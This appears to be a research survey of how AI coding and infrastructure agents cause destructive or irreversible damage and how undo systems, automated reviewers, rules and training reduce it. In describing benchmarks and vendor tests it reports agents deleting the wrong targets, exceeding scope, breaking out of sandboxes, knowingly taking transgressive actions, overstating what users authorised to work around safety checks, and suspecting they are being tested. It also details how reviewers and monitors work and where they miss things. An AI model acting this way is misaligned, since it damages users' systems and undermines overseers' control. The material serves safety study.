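For online services, GoEX looks up the reverse of an action in a table and asks the model for one if the table has no entry. It then records whether the reverse worked, on the principle that the model should be allowed to be wrong at most once. Even one mistake is too many if the action deletes a company's only database. Developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves and limit the agent to the actions it lists.

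Patil and colleagues accept that some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. For these, GoEX limits which credentials the agent receives, so someone who asks it to send a chat message does not also give it access to their bank. The first version chose credentials with a crude test, looking for the name of the service in the user's request. The paper presents a design and working software but does not report how often its undo succeeds.

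### STRATUS: undo a repair that makes things worse

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested undo in an agent system that repairs cloud services without human help. One agent detects a fault, another diagnoses it, a third carries out a repair and a fourth undoes the repair if it fails. The agents that detect and diagnose faults can read the system's state but not change it.

STRATUS needs a number for how badly the system is doing. Chen and colleagues define severity as

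μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

where A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service promises (such as a maximum response time), L the number of unhealthy machines, and each w a positive weight. If the whole system is down, μ is infinite. A repair then goes through these steps:

1. STRATUS records the current state and its severity.
2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands, while no other STRATUS agent may change anything.
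3. STRATUS measures the severity again. If it is no higher than before, the changes stay.
4. If it is higher, or the system has crashed, the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest. The repair agent can then try another plan, up to a limit of nine retries.

In one example from Chen and colleagues, a repair raises the severity from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so STRATUS keeps the repair. In another, a faulty program image raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then 30, and the undo agent returns it to 15. Each repair therefore ends at or below the severity at which it began, so a series of repairs can never end above the starting level. Chen and colleagues call this property transactional no-regression.

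The proof assumes that every undo restores the earlier state exactly. STRATUS tries to ensure this by refusing any action that has no undo or replacing it with one that does. For example, when the agent asks to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume instead. Chen and colleagues concede that perfect undo remains difficult when applications keep their own state or interact with outside services, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands.

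The guarantee also has limits. It covers only the state after each repair, so customers still experience a severity of 30 until the undo finishes. The lock restrains STRATUS's own agents but not an engineer who edits the same settings by hand. And because severity counts only alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines, STRATUS would keep a change that deleted a year of refund records if it caused none of these.

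With GPT-4o as its model, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, a set of simulated cloud faults. The best competing agent solved 6. Chen and colleagues then tested STRATUS with parts removed. It solved 2 problems when limited to one attempt at each, and 3 when it could retry but had to continue from the state the failed repair had left. Most of the gain came from combining retries with undo, because failed repairs tended to leave the cloud system harder to fix.

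Thirteen problems is a small sample, and GPT-4o is an old model. *Incident-Arena* (2026) also notes that AIOpsLab counts a repair as successful if every service is running afterwards, a check that would miss lost data. However, Chen and colleagues inspected the successful AIOpsLab repairs and found that they addressed the cause or trigger of the fault. On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems, but in eight problems it benefited from a quirk of the simulation that made the injected fault disappear when a failed component was restarted. Restarting would not usually fix a real misconfiguration.

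*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research survey, lists rollback of agents' actions among its recommended practices. According to the survey, the evidence for these practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments, so STRATUS's success rate is not a reliable forecast for a live cloud.

### Half-finished changes

A change is hardest to undo when a fault interrupts it partway through, because neither the old state nor the new one is in place. UndoBench tests this situation. Sah and colleagues ran each task twice with the same random seed, once normally and once with a fault, so they could count recoveries only among tasks the agent could otherwise complete.

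In the main test, the service made the change but its confirmation never arrived. Two small open models completed 83.5 percent of tasks when there was no fault and recovered in 46.7 percent of cases when there was one. Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed about 79 percent of tasks without a fault. When they simply retried after the fault, they recovered in only about 21 percent of cases, mostly because the retry repeated a change that had already gone through. When every service supported idempotency keys, the models' recovery rate rose to 97 percent.

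When the fault struck in the middle of a change, the commercial models never recovered by retrying on four tasks with several parts, even with a key on each request. Checking the system's state before retrying raised the recovery rate to 26 percent, but all of those recoveries came from one cloud task. In that task, the agent could see that the new server already existed and only had to redirect traffic to it. In a git task, a leftover lock file blocked every further command, and the recovery method had no step for removing it.

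Sah and colleagues also tested a cut-down version of their undo system, EvoUndo, which kept a journal of its changes but had no prepared reverse actions and could not query the remote service. In the main test, it recovered 43.9 percent of the time, about as often as simple retrying (42.8 percent). To undo a change, an operator therefore needs not only a record of what the agent attempted but also knowledge of what actually happened and a tested action that reverses it.

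An undo can itself be interrupted. Gray required that running an undo twice should do no further damage, so that it could safely restart after a crash. UndoBench includes faults during an undo in its classification but has not yet tested them.

### The expected loss from one deletion

A hypothetical calculation shows how much a tested backup is worth. All the figures are invented. Suppose the shop's agent has a 5 percent chance each year of deleting the orders database by mistake. Losing the data for good would cost $400,000. A successful restore would still cost $20,000 in lost sales and staff time. If r is the chance that the restore works, the expected loss per year is

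0.05 × [r × $20,000 + (1 − r) × $400,000]

| Backup | Chance that the restore works | Average loss per accident | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $400,000 | $20,000 |
| Separate, never tested | 60% | $172,000 | $8,600 |
| Separate, with a test restore every night | 98% | $27,600 | $1,380 |
| Tested every night, but deleted along with the database | 0 | $400,000 | $20,000 |

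Testing the copy reduces the expected loss by $7,220 a year, so it pays for itself if it costs less than that. GitLab's failed backups show why the figure in the untested row should be low.

The last row describes a backup that passes its test every night but is useless in this accident. At PocketOS, the command that deleted the volume also deleted the customer's own backups, so their number and age made no difference. The backups would still have helped after a disk failure, which is one reason an operator can wrongly feel well protected.

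An agent with a credential that can delete the backup may not delete it in every accident. If the backup is lost in half of the accidents, the chance of a successful restore falls from 98 to 49 percent and the expected loss rises to $10,690. An attacker who has taken over the agent to do damage will delete the backup whenever possible, making the expected loss the same as with no backup. The restore test should therefore include an attempt to delete the backup with the agent's credential, and that attempt should fail.

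### Whether easy undo encourages riskier use

People may take more risks when they know they can recover. An engineer with a good backup might stop reading the agent's proposals, or let it work on production sooner than planned. Brown and Patterson wanted undo to make operators more willing to experiment, because this helps them solve unfamiliar problems. They left the effect of undo on operators' behaviour to later experiments with human subjects.

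STRATUS shows that being able to undo changes can lead an agent to make more attempts, at least where its designers intend this. It retried at least once in more than 80 percent of the AIOpsLab problems and at least five times in more than 30 percent. Most of its successes came from retrying, but on a live system each failed attempt could also have disrupted customers before the undo finished.

In the shop's case, more accidents of the same kind would not easily cancel the benefit of a tested backup. With the backup, an accident costs $27,600 on average, so an engineer's carelessness would have to raise the yearly chance of one from 5 to about 72 percent before the expected loss returned to $20,000.

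The objection is stronger if the shop's owners, reassured by their nightly restores, give the agent work that could cause harm a backup can't reverse. Suppose they let it handle customer records, which it could leak. A 5 percent yearly chance of a leak costing $400,000 adds $20,000 to the expected loss, more than the $18,620 that the backup saved.

The shop can avoid this by using the class of each action to decide whether the agent may take it without approval. It might let the agent change the number of servers and retry on its own, with a cap on attempts like the one Odmark and colleagues use, but hold every customer email until a person has read it. The weak point is the classification, because an agent or engineer who mistakes a permanent action for a restorable one will give it the least scrutiny.

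## The case for trained judgement and automated review

Permission rules, lists of low-risk tasks and undo plans all depend on somebody classifying actions in advance. The online shop's rules let its agent delete vol-19, an idle staging volume, because nobody had foreseen that it might hold the only copy of a colleague's results. Supporters of trained judgement argue that no set of rules will ever be complete, because the harm a command does often depends on details that emerge only when the agent is about to run it. By then the agent knows the request, the name of the target and whatever it has just read about the target, which the people who wrote the rules did not. A competent engineer who saw a colleague's files on the volume would ask before deleting it. An agent trained to do the same could stop a harmful command that no rule forbids, and a second model could check the commands the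 agent decides to run.

### Training an agent to ask

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Rewarding only completed tasks teaches the agent to guess rather than ask. Suppose one task is to remove an old test database when two databases fit the description, and the score is 1 if the right one is gone at the end and 0 otherwise. If nobody in the simulated company answers questions, an agent that stops to ask scores 0, while an agent that guesses scores 1 half the time.

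A developer can change this by adding a simulated user who answers questions and by penalising wrong deletions. Let c be a small deduction for taking up the user's time, L the penalty for deleting the wrong database, and p the chance that the agent's guess is right. Asking scores 1 − c. Guessing scores p − (1 − p)L on average, so it pays only if

p > 1 − c/(1 + L)

When c is 0.1 and there is no penalty, the agent does best to guess whenever it is more than 90 percent sure. A penalty of 9 raises this threshold to 99 percent, and a penalty of 99 raises it to 99.9 percent. The developer can therefore set a low threshold for creating a file and a very high one for deleting a database.

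Penalizing an agent for damage during training works only if the grader detects the damage, so the grader has to inspect the whole simulated system as well as the intended target. The training also needs clear requests, on which the agent loses points if it asks for confirmation. Otherwise the agent will learn to ask about everything, and engineers will get used to saying yes without reading. Even with this training, an agent will delete the wrong database if it is 99.9 percent sure it has the right one, which is the main reason to add a second model to review its actions.

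A product's design can also work against this training. Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with an automated reviewer. According to Anthropic's documentation, it also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's request explicitly relies on them. The reviewer then has to catch mistakes that a question could have prevented.

### What the reviewer in auto mode receives

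Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may overstep while trying to help, misjudge what a command will affect, follow instructions that an attacker has planted, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned the reviewer to the first two because it had examples of them from internal testing. In its incident log, one agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a project) from a shared server, and another tried to change the structure of a production database. The PocketOS deletion seems to have had both of these causes, since the agent used a credential it had come across and apparently mistook a production volume for a staging one.

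The reviewer receives only part of the session's record. The table describes the reviews that Claude Code itself requests, but in many sessions Anthropic's servers now carry out the review as part of the main model's request.

| Information | Does the reviewer receive it? | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The user's messages | Yes | They show what the user authorised |
| Commands and other tool calls | Yes, except read-only lookups | They show what is about to happen |
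| The project's standing instructions | Yes | A rule such as "never force push" applies to both models |
| Claude's explanations | No | Claude cannot argue the reviewer into approving |
| Files, web pages and command results | No | Planted instructions cannot reach the reviewer, but neither can useful facts |
| Whether a git project has unsaved work | Yes, before commands that would discard it | The reviewer can tell what the user might lose |

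Anthropic also tried giving the reviewer other combinations of information. Adding Claude's messages and the command results made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions. Given only the tool calls, the reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

At the shop, the reviewer would receive the request "remove the old test database" and the command to delete orders-test, but not the list showing that orders-test is a production system. An operator can supply some of the missing information with a hook, a small program that runs after a tool call and attaches a note for the reviewer. For example, the hook could note that the refunds page used the database four minutes ago.

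### Which actions go to the reviewer

Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which can allow a command, forbid it or require a prompt. It then allows read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including most shell commands and network requests. Claude Code suspends any user rule broad enough to allow arbitrary programs when it enters auto mode, because the riskiest commands would otherwise never reach the reviewer.

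The review design that Anthropic described in March 2026 has two stages. A fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, gives a yes or no. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning through it. The second stage clears most false alarms but also lets a few more dangerous actions through. In both stages, the model is instructed to judge what an action would do rather than how the command looks. When Claude delegates work to another agent, the reviewer checks the task before it starts, each action, and the final report, though at that last check it can only add a warning.

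### Anthropic's rules on irreversible actions

Anthropic's current rules block a long list of actions by default, including production deployments and migrations, mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to DNS records (which direct web addresses to servers), and "terraform destroy", the command that removed DataTalks.Club's platform. A more general rule, which covers deletions not on the list, blocks Claude from deleting anything that holds lasting data unless Claude created it in the same session or the user named it.

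Some of these rules came after the launch. *Claude Code v2.1.182 to v2.1.183 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) reports that a June release added blocks on destructive git commands and on commands that destroy infrastructure. So a system built on judgement still relies partly on rules that someone had to think of.

Anthropic divides blocks into hard denials, which no request can override, and soft denials, which cover destructive actions. The block on sending sensitive data outside the organisation is a hard denial. An operator can lift a soft denial by writing an exception, and a user can lift one by describing the exact action in a message. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not. An approval normally covers only one action.

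One incident in Anthropic's log closely resembles the shop's. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The rules block this because the user had not identified the job. They should also block the deletion of orders-test, even though the reviewer has no information showing that the database is live.

The reviewer also considers the operator's description of the environment, which is written in ordinary prose. By default, it trusts only the project folder and the servers that already store the project's code. Until the operator lists the production systems, it treats any host with "prod" or "production" in its name as sensitive. That default would not cover a live database called orders-test, so the shop would have to list it.

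The automated reviewer also enforces limits that the user types into the conversation. If an engineer writes "wait until I review before deploying", the reviewer blocks deployments until the engineer lifts the restriction, and Claude cannot lift it by concluding that the review has taken place. This is stronger than the code freeze at Replit, which nothing enforced. But the limit exists only in the conversation and can disappear when the harness shortens a long session, so Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for any limit that must hold.

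### When control returns to a person

Most blocked commands do not interrupt the user. Claude receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer path, not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the reviewer returns no verdict, the command does not run. An operator can require human approval for particular commands, so the shop could leave routine commands to the reviewer and have an engineer approve every deletion.

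During an unattended run, there may be nobody to ask about a blocked action. In March, Claude Code ended such a run once it reached the limit on blocked actions. Under the current rules, the action stays blocked but Claude keeps working. This prevents a few false alarms from ruining an overnight job, but it also lets an agent continue after 20 blocked commands, when many operators would want it to stop.

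### From research preview to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as a research preview. Less than five months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several plans would start in auto mode.

| Date in 2026 | Status of auto mode |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Research preview on the Team plan |
| 10 July | Available to all Claude Code users |
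| 14 August | Default on the Pro, Max and Team plans; optional on Enterprise, the Claude API, and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms |
| By late November | Default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan |

Manual approval is still the default mode for unattended runs and for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable mode called Auto-review.

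Anthropic's advice has changed less than the default. In March, it recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. In August, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and it says in its documentation that the mode "does not guarantee safety". An engineer who accepts the default and uses Claude on a production system therefore goes against Anthropic's advice, unless they add approval prompts for high-stakes changes.

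### AgentTrust: which threats fixed rules can stop

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) argues that whether a fixed rule can stop a threat depends on the type of threat. Lexical threats contain recognisable text that a rule can match, such as a command that erases a whole disk. Semantic threats look the same as legitimate actions. An engineer may read a stored password to repair a service, and an intruder may use the same command to steal it, so a rule that blocks the theft also blocks the repair.

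Yang tested rules and models on collections of agent actions. The system had to allow each action, allow it with a warning, send it to a person or block it, and only the exact answer counted as correct. On 630 actions of a familiar kind, an existing set of 170 rules scored 95.4 percent and the best model scored 91.0 percent. On 189 actions from a new collection, which an independent annotator had also labelled, the rules scored 48.1 percent, while Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 scored between 83.6 and 85.2 percent.

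To address the objection that he had written too few rules, Yang wrote more for cloud systems, using separate examples of the same kinds of threat, and ran the test again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the eight categories and for the whole collection.

| Kind of action | Original rules | With the added rules | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud accounts and secrets | 40 | 70 | 100 |
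| Outgoing network traffic | 52 | 65 | 83 |
| Deployment pipelines | 36 | 48 | 96 |
| Software packages | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Databases | 29 | 29 | 86 |
| Whole collection | 48 | 56 | 85 |

The database result supports Yang's argument well, but the boundary between semantic categories and the rest is less sharp than he claims. He writes that the added rules improved no semantic category, but scores rose by 13 points for network traffic and 12 for deployment pipelines, both of which he classes as semantic. The categories average only about 24 actions each, so a few cases can shift a score noticeably. Just over half of the collection consists of semantic threats and attacks, far more than a company would see in ordinary work.

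Yang's reasoning also applies to model reviewers. A model that reads only the command cannot tell a harmful command from an identical harmless one. It needs context, such as the user's request or the purpose of the database. Yang assumes an attacker who disguises harmful actions, so we can learn little from his results about a well-meaning agent that picks the wrong database.

On the familiar actions, combining rules with a model worked best. The rules decided first, and Sonnet 4.6 could only make a verdict stricter, if its confidence was high enough. Accuracy rose to 98.3 percent, and the share of dangerous actions that got through fell from 6.1 to 0.9 percent. On the new collection, the model did better without the rules, which wrongly flagged 22 percent of harmless actions.

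AgentTrust also learns from its decisions by turning newly found lexical threats into rules and storing semantic cases as examples for the model to consult. Copying the verdict from the most similar past case was right only about 58 percent of the time, because harmful and harmless cases look so alike. Consulting past cases helped much more when AgentTrust stored only those on which two models had agreed, raising accuracy on 98 actions from 70 to 84 percent.

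### Shared blind spots, missing facts and mistaken consent

In auto mode, both the agent and the reviewer are normally Claude models, so they may miss the same commands, as agents that vote on an action can. The reviewer is Sonnet 5 by default, but if it is unavailable, the model doing the work may also review it. Withholding the agent's explanations keeps it from passing its mistake to the reviewer, but does not help if both models would make the same mistake independently. In Yang's results, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 often made different mistakes, which gives some reason for optimism. When AgentTrust kept only the cases on which the two models agreed, the share of correct ones rose from 70 to 97 percent, though this meant discarding 38 percent of the cases.

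Missing facts are harder to deal with, because the reviewer cannot block a deletion over a dependency that nobody has recorded, and it may mistake a user's uninformed agreement for consent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. At DataTalks.Club, a reviewer would not have received the contents of the state file, so it could have treated the owner's agreement to "terraform destroy" as explicit consent and let the command run.

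A reviewer also reduces accidents without eliminating them. In the March tests, Anthropic's reviewer missed 17 percent of 52 real overeager actions. The hypothetical agent described earlier had a 63 percent chance of issuing a ruinous command in a month. A reviewer with the same miss rate would cut the monthly chance of such a command getting through to about 16 percent, but the chance over a year would still be about 87 percent.

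Supporters reply that the alternatives miss dangerous commands too. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, paid testers caught far fewer planted dangerous commands than auto mode did. Yang's original rules let through more than half of the dangerous actions in the new collection. The reply is convincing for users who approve prompts without reading them or have switched the prompts off, but weaker for engineers who carefully check every production command. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for them.

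## Do agents notice unclear instructions and costly mistakes?

An engineer might tell an agent to "remove the old test database" without knowing that two databases fit the description. Unless the agent notices, nobody will ask which one the engineer means, because any reviewer steps in only after the agent has chosen a database. People who rely on the agent's trained judgement therefore assume that it can tell when a request could refer to several things, and that it takes more care when a mistake would do more harm. An agent with both abilities could be fairly safe even with broad permissions. Others want limits outside the model, mainly because an agent without these abilities will run a wrong command as readily as a right one.

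*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tests whether coding agents notice unclear instructions and costly mistakes. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, gives agents routine software operations tasks. None of the requests is malicious, but most leave something out.

### How UnderSpecBench varies an instruction

The benchmark has 69 families of tasks, such as deleting old branches, rolling back a release and silencing an alert. Each is a simplified version of a real operation, based on a documented incident, a security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool. GitLab's 2017 deletion is one of the incidents. Ji and colleagues then varied three features of the instruction:

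- Intent clarity has four levels. The clearest states the action in full, and the others remove context and add hints that the system is in production.
- Target certainty also has four levels, from a complete and unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
- Blast radius has two levels. The instruction places the work either in a contained setting or in a shared or production system, where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it.

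The 4 × 4 × 2 design gives 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in all. Ji and colleagues wrote the clearest version of each task by hand and produced the other 31 by swapping phrases. The files, tools and correct action stayed the same, so any change in an agent's behaviour comes from the wording.

The three features correspond to information used in access control. In a standard NIST model, whether a request is allowed depends on the caller, the action, the object and the environment. The caller is the same throughout UnderSpecBench, and each feature removes or changes information about one of the other three factors.

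Each run took place in a container with restricted network access and no approval prompts. The agents used real git and file commands, but imitations of heavier systems such as Kubernetes.

### One task in four wordings

One family asks the agent to delete a temporary branch. The wording below is invented but follows the levels Ji and colleagues describe.

| What changes | Instruction | What a careful agent would do |
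|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Delete the branch temp/login-test from the development repository." | Delete it |
| Target | "Delete the old temp branch from the development repository." | List the branches and ask which one |
| Intent | "temp/login-test is still there and we release tonight." | Ask whether the user wants it deleted |
| Blast radius | "Delete the branch temp/login-test from the repository every team releases from." | Check the name and who uses the branch, then delete it |

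Suppose the repository has three temporary branches and the user means temp/login-test. A run is a *safe success* if the agent deletes that branch and changes nothing else. It counts as *wrong target* if the agent deletes temp/login-fix, which belongs to a colleague, and as *excessive scope* if the agent does more than the job requires, for example by force-deleting the right branch, which skips git's check for unmerged work. A command that deletes all three branches has both faults. Ji and colleagues call a run with either fault an overstep.

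A program scores each run by comparing the system before and after, using a list of what the agent should change and what it must leave alone. An agent that deletes the wrong branch therefore gets no credit for reporting success.

### How often agents acted on a guess

Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of three models and three harnesses. The harnesses were OpenCode, which is open source, and Claude Code and Codex, which come from the developers of the models they ran.

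| Harness and model | Safe success, % of all runs | Overstep, % of all runs | Overstep, % of runs with an action | Asked a question, % of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 58 | 38.3 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 56 | 44.5 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 32.2 | 56 | 10.5 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 32.6 | 68 | 31.8 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 56 | 1.7 |

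In the paper, agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which they acted, and in 27.0 to 46.3 percent of all runs. The abstract incorrectly presents the higher range, the paper's headline figure, as a share of all runs. Operators need the lower range to estimate how often a request leads to a crossed boundary, and the higher range to judge the risk when they see that an agent has just changed something.

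DeepSeek-v4 had both the most safe successes and the most oversteps, because it acted in 83 percent of runs and almost never asked. It would have ranked first on a benchmark that counted only completed tasks.

The next table shows how each feature of the instruction affected the results, pooled across all five combinations. The last three columns cover only runs where the agent acted. A run can have both faults, so the columns do not add up to 100.

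| Instruction | Agent acted, % | Safe success, % | Wrong target, % | Excessive scope, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target certain | 70.9 | 67.9 | 9.6 | 31.4 |
| Target least certain | 59.5 | 8.6 | 75.1 | 87.0 |
| Intent clear | 72.3 | 50.9 | 31.9 | 47.3 |
| Intent least clear | 58.5 | 29.4 | 50.4 | 66.3 |
| Small blast radius | 65.5 | 42.4 | 37.3 | 54.9 |
| Large blast radius | 64.0 | 43.0 | 37.6 | 54.3 |

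Unclear targets caused by far the most damage. Multiplying the columns gives the outcomes per 100 requests. With a fully named target, the agents act on about 71, complete 48 safely and overstep in 23. With the vaguest target, they act a little less often, on about 60, but complete only 5 safely and overstep in 54. The logs show that the agents had no trouble using the tools. They picked a plausible object from the surrounding files and acted on it without confirming that it was the right one.

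The pooled figures are weighted towards DeepSeek-v4, which contributed more scored runs than the other models, and this hides a difference between models. As the target became less certain, Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code reduced its rate of acting from 65.3 to 36.4 percent, while DeepSeek-v4's rate fell only from 82.9 to 81.3 percent. Some agents notice a missing target at least part of the time.

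### Whether danger made agents more careful

An agent trained with the penalties described earlier would need to be surer of its target before a more damaging deletion. UnderSpecBench found almost no such adjustment. Agents acted on 65.5 percent of requests with a small blast radius and 64.0 percent of those with a large one, and when they acted, they overstepped about as often in both groups. They refused outright in 0.5 percent of runs when the blast radius was small and 1.0 percent when it was large.

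This is weaker evidence of recklessness than it looks, because the averages mix clear requests with unclear ones, and an agent should carry out a clear request even in production. Comparing unclear requests in production with unclear requests in development would be more informative, but Ji and colleagues do not report that comparison. The larger blast radius also existed only in the wording, so an agent that inspected the system would have found the same branches and files as before. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 asked more often when the stakes were higher, in 47.1 percent of runs compared with 42.0 percent, though Ji and colleagues describe this as flat.

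The type of system affected how often agents exceeded the necessary scope much more than the description of the danger did. Ji and colleagues sorted the tasks into nine groups by what the agent changes. In seven of them, which include branches, build files and stored packages, agents exceeded the scope in 14.4 to 37.6 percent of runs. In the two groups that involve live services, they did so in 59.8 percent of runs for deployment and traffic and 77.2 percent for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. These appear to be shares of all runs, including those in which the agent did nothing.

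Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to how such systems work. Deleting a branch affects one object, but silencing a single alert means editing a shared configuration that also governs other alerts, so an agent can understand the request and still change too much. The exact rates are uncertain because the infrastructure group has seven families in the list of tasks but three in the discussion of limitations. The scoring also depends on a single author-written definition of the smallest sufficient change, and engineers may disagree about that more often for a traffic rule than for a branch. Even so, the gap is large, and it appears in the systems where infrastructure agents do much of their work.

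### When agents ask instead of acting

Agents that did not act usually asked a question or stopped after a plan or a dry run, leaving the user to work out what was missing. They seldom refused. A language model classified how these runs ended, and a person who checked 100 of the classifications agreed with 85.

Agents asked questions steadily more often as the target became less certain, but not as the intent became less clear. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 30.2 percent of runs at the clearest level of intent, 63.1 percent at the third level, and 49.6 percent at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent something definite to ask, such as which of three branches to delete, while a vague overall purpose leaves it with no obvious question, so it guesses or stops.

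The harness also affected how often agents asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 percent of runs in Codex and 10.5 percent in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues conjecture that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a dedicated tool, and they advise operators to choose a harness that has one. They did not test this by adding the tool to OpenCode, and the two harnesses differ in other ways.

However, asking more questions did not reduce mistakes. The same model overstepped in 32.6 percent of runs in Codex and 32.2 percent in OpenCode, while its safe successes fell from 25.3 to 15.5 percent. The additional questions seem to have replaced dry runs and work that would have gone well, while the model kept making bad guesses. Haiku 4.5 did better on both measures in Claude Code than in OpenCode, but only by one or two percentage points. An operator who judges a harness by how often its agent asks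 could therefore get more interruptions without more safety. It is more useful to measure whether the agent asks about the requests it would otherwise have got wrong.

### What UnderSpecBench leaves out

The agents worked in simplified containers without approval gates. A real company's tickets, chat messages and ownership records might have shown which branch the user meant, and a reviewer might have caught some of the wrong choices. Nobody was there to answer questions, so asking a good one could only help an agent avoid an overstep. The published rates are also inconsistent with the paper's definitions. Every run should be a safe success, an overstep or a run that accomplished nothing, but the rates for the three add up to more than 100 percent in every combination.

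A more serious limitation is that the results come from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, which were small models when they came out and are several generations old as of December 2026. The results are good evidence that agents can complete tasks without noticing that they are guessing, but they don't reliably indicate how often the strongest current agents do so.

### Tests of destructive actions in newer models

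Developers' own tests suggest that newer models cause damage much less often. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, gives failure rates on a test of destructive behaviour in production. Claude Opus 4.5, from the same generation as Haiku 4.5, failed 25.0 percent of the time, compared with 8.2 percent for Opus 4.6 and 0.8 percent for Mythos Preview.

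A companion page, *Claude Code*, describes another Anthropic test, based on real internal sessions in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files or stopping jobs without permission. Anthropic cut each session off just before the destructive action and had Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each continue from there. Another model judged whether the next action was destructive. Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 on this test too.

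The trend continued in later releases. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as much less likely than its recent predecessors to take actions that are hard to reverse. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data.

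Other tests measure whether an agent respects a boundary when the task is hard. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and ran them through more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which had no solution inside the sandbox. Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5, 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 percent for Mythos 5. OpenAI built a similar test after the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

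These are large improvements, but in a different ability. An agent in a sandbox can tell which side of the boundary it is on and has to stay there, even if that means failing. An agent told to delete "the old temp branch" has permission to delete a branch but hasn't been told clearly which one. It could stay inside every sandbox and still delete the wrong branch. The destructive-action tests are more relevant because they concern the damage an action can do, but their published results do not separate clear requests from unclear ones.

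In an OpenAI test, GPT-5.5 scored 94 percent on asking for confirmation in general and almost 100 percent for financial transactions and high-stakes messages, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5*. This is evidence that a model can learn to ask more reliably when the stakes are higher, a pattern that barely appeared in UnderSpecBench. Mowshowitz worries that the habit may not carry over to kinds of action that OpenAI did not think to test. On a separate test of accidental data deletion, GPT-5.5 had about two-thirds fewer incidents than GPT-5.2-Codex and could recover the data about half the time.

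An agent may also notice a problem and carry on. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that analysis of the model's internal activity indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. If so, recognising danger better would not have been enough to stop it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the newer model was less likely to disregard explicit constraints. In rare cases, though, it worked around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic found these and similar cases in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored.

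Test results may also overstate how well the models behave. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, writing that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

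### How much a clearer instruction helps

Users can remove some of the ambiguity by naming the exact resource, which Ji and colleagues call the easiest remedy. In their results, it cut oversteps from about 54 to 23 per 100 requests. That is still too many for production, although some of those requests were still vague about what to do.

Stating the limits of a task can also help. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studied harmless requests on which agents do more than the user asked, such as deleting unrelated files. It compared pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether the prompt spelled out what the agent was allowed to do. In the Claude Code harness, agents never exceeded their task when the prompt included that statement, but did so in 17.1 percent of scenarios without it, which is consistent with 13 of 76 pairs. Removing the statement also raised the rate by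 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points on each of the models that the harnesses shared.

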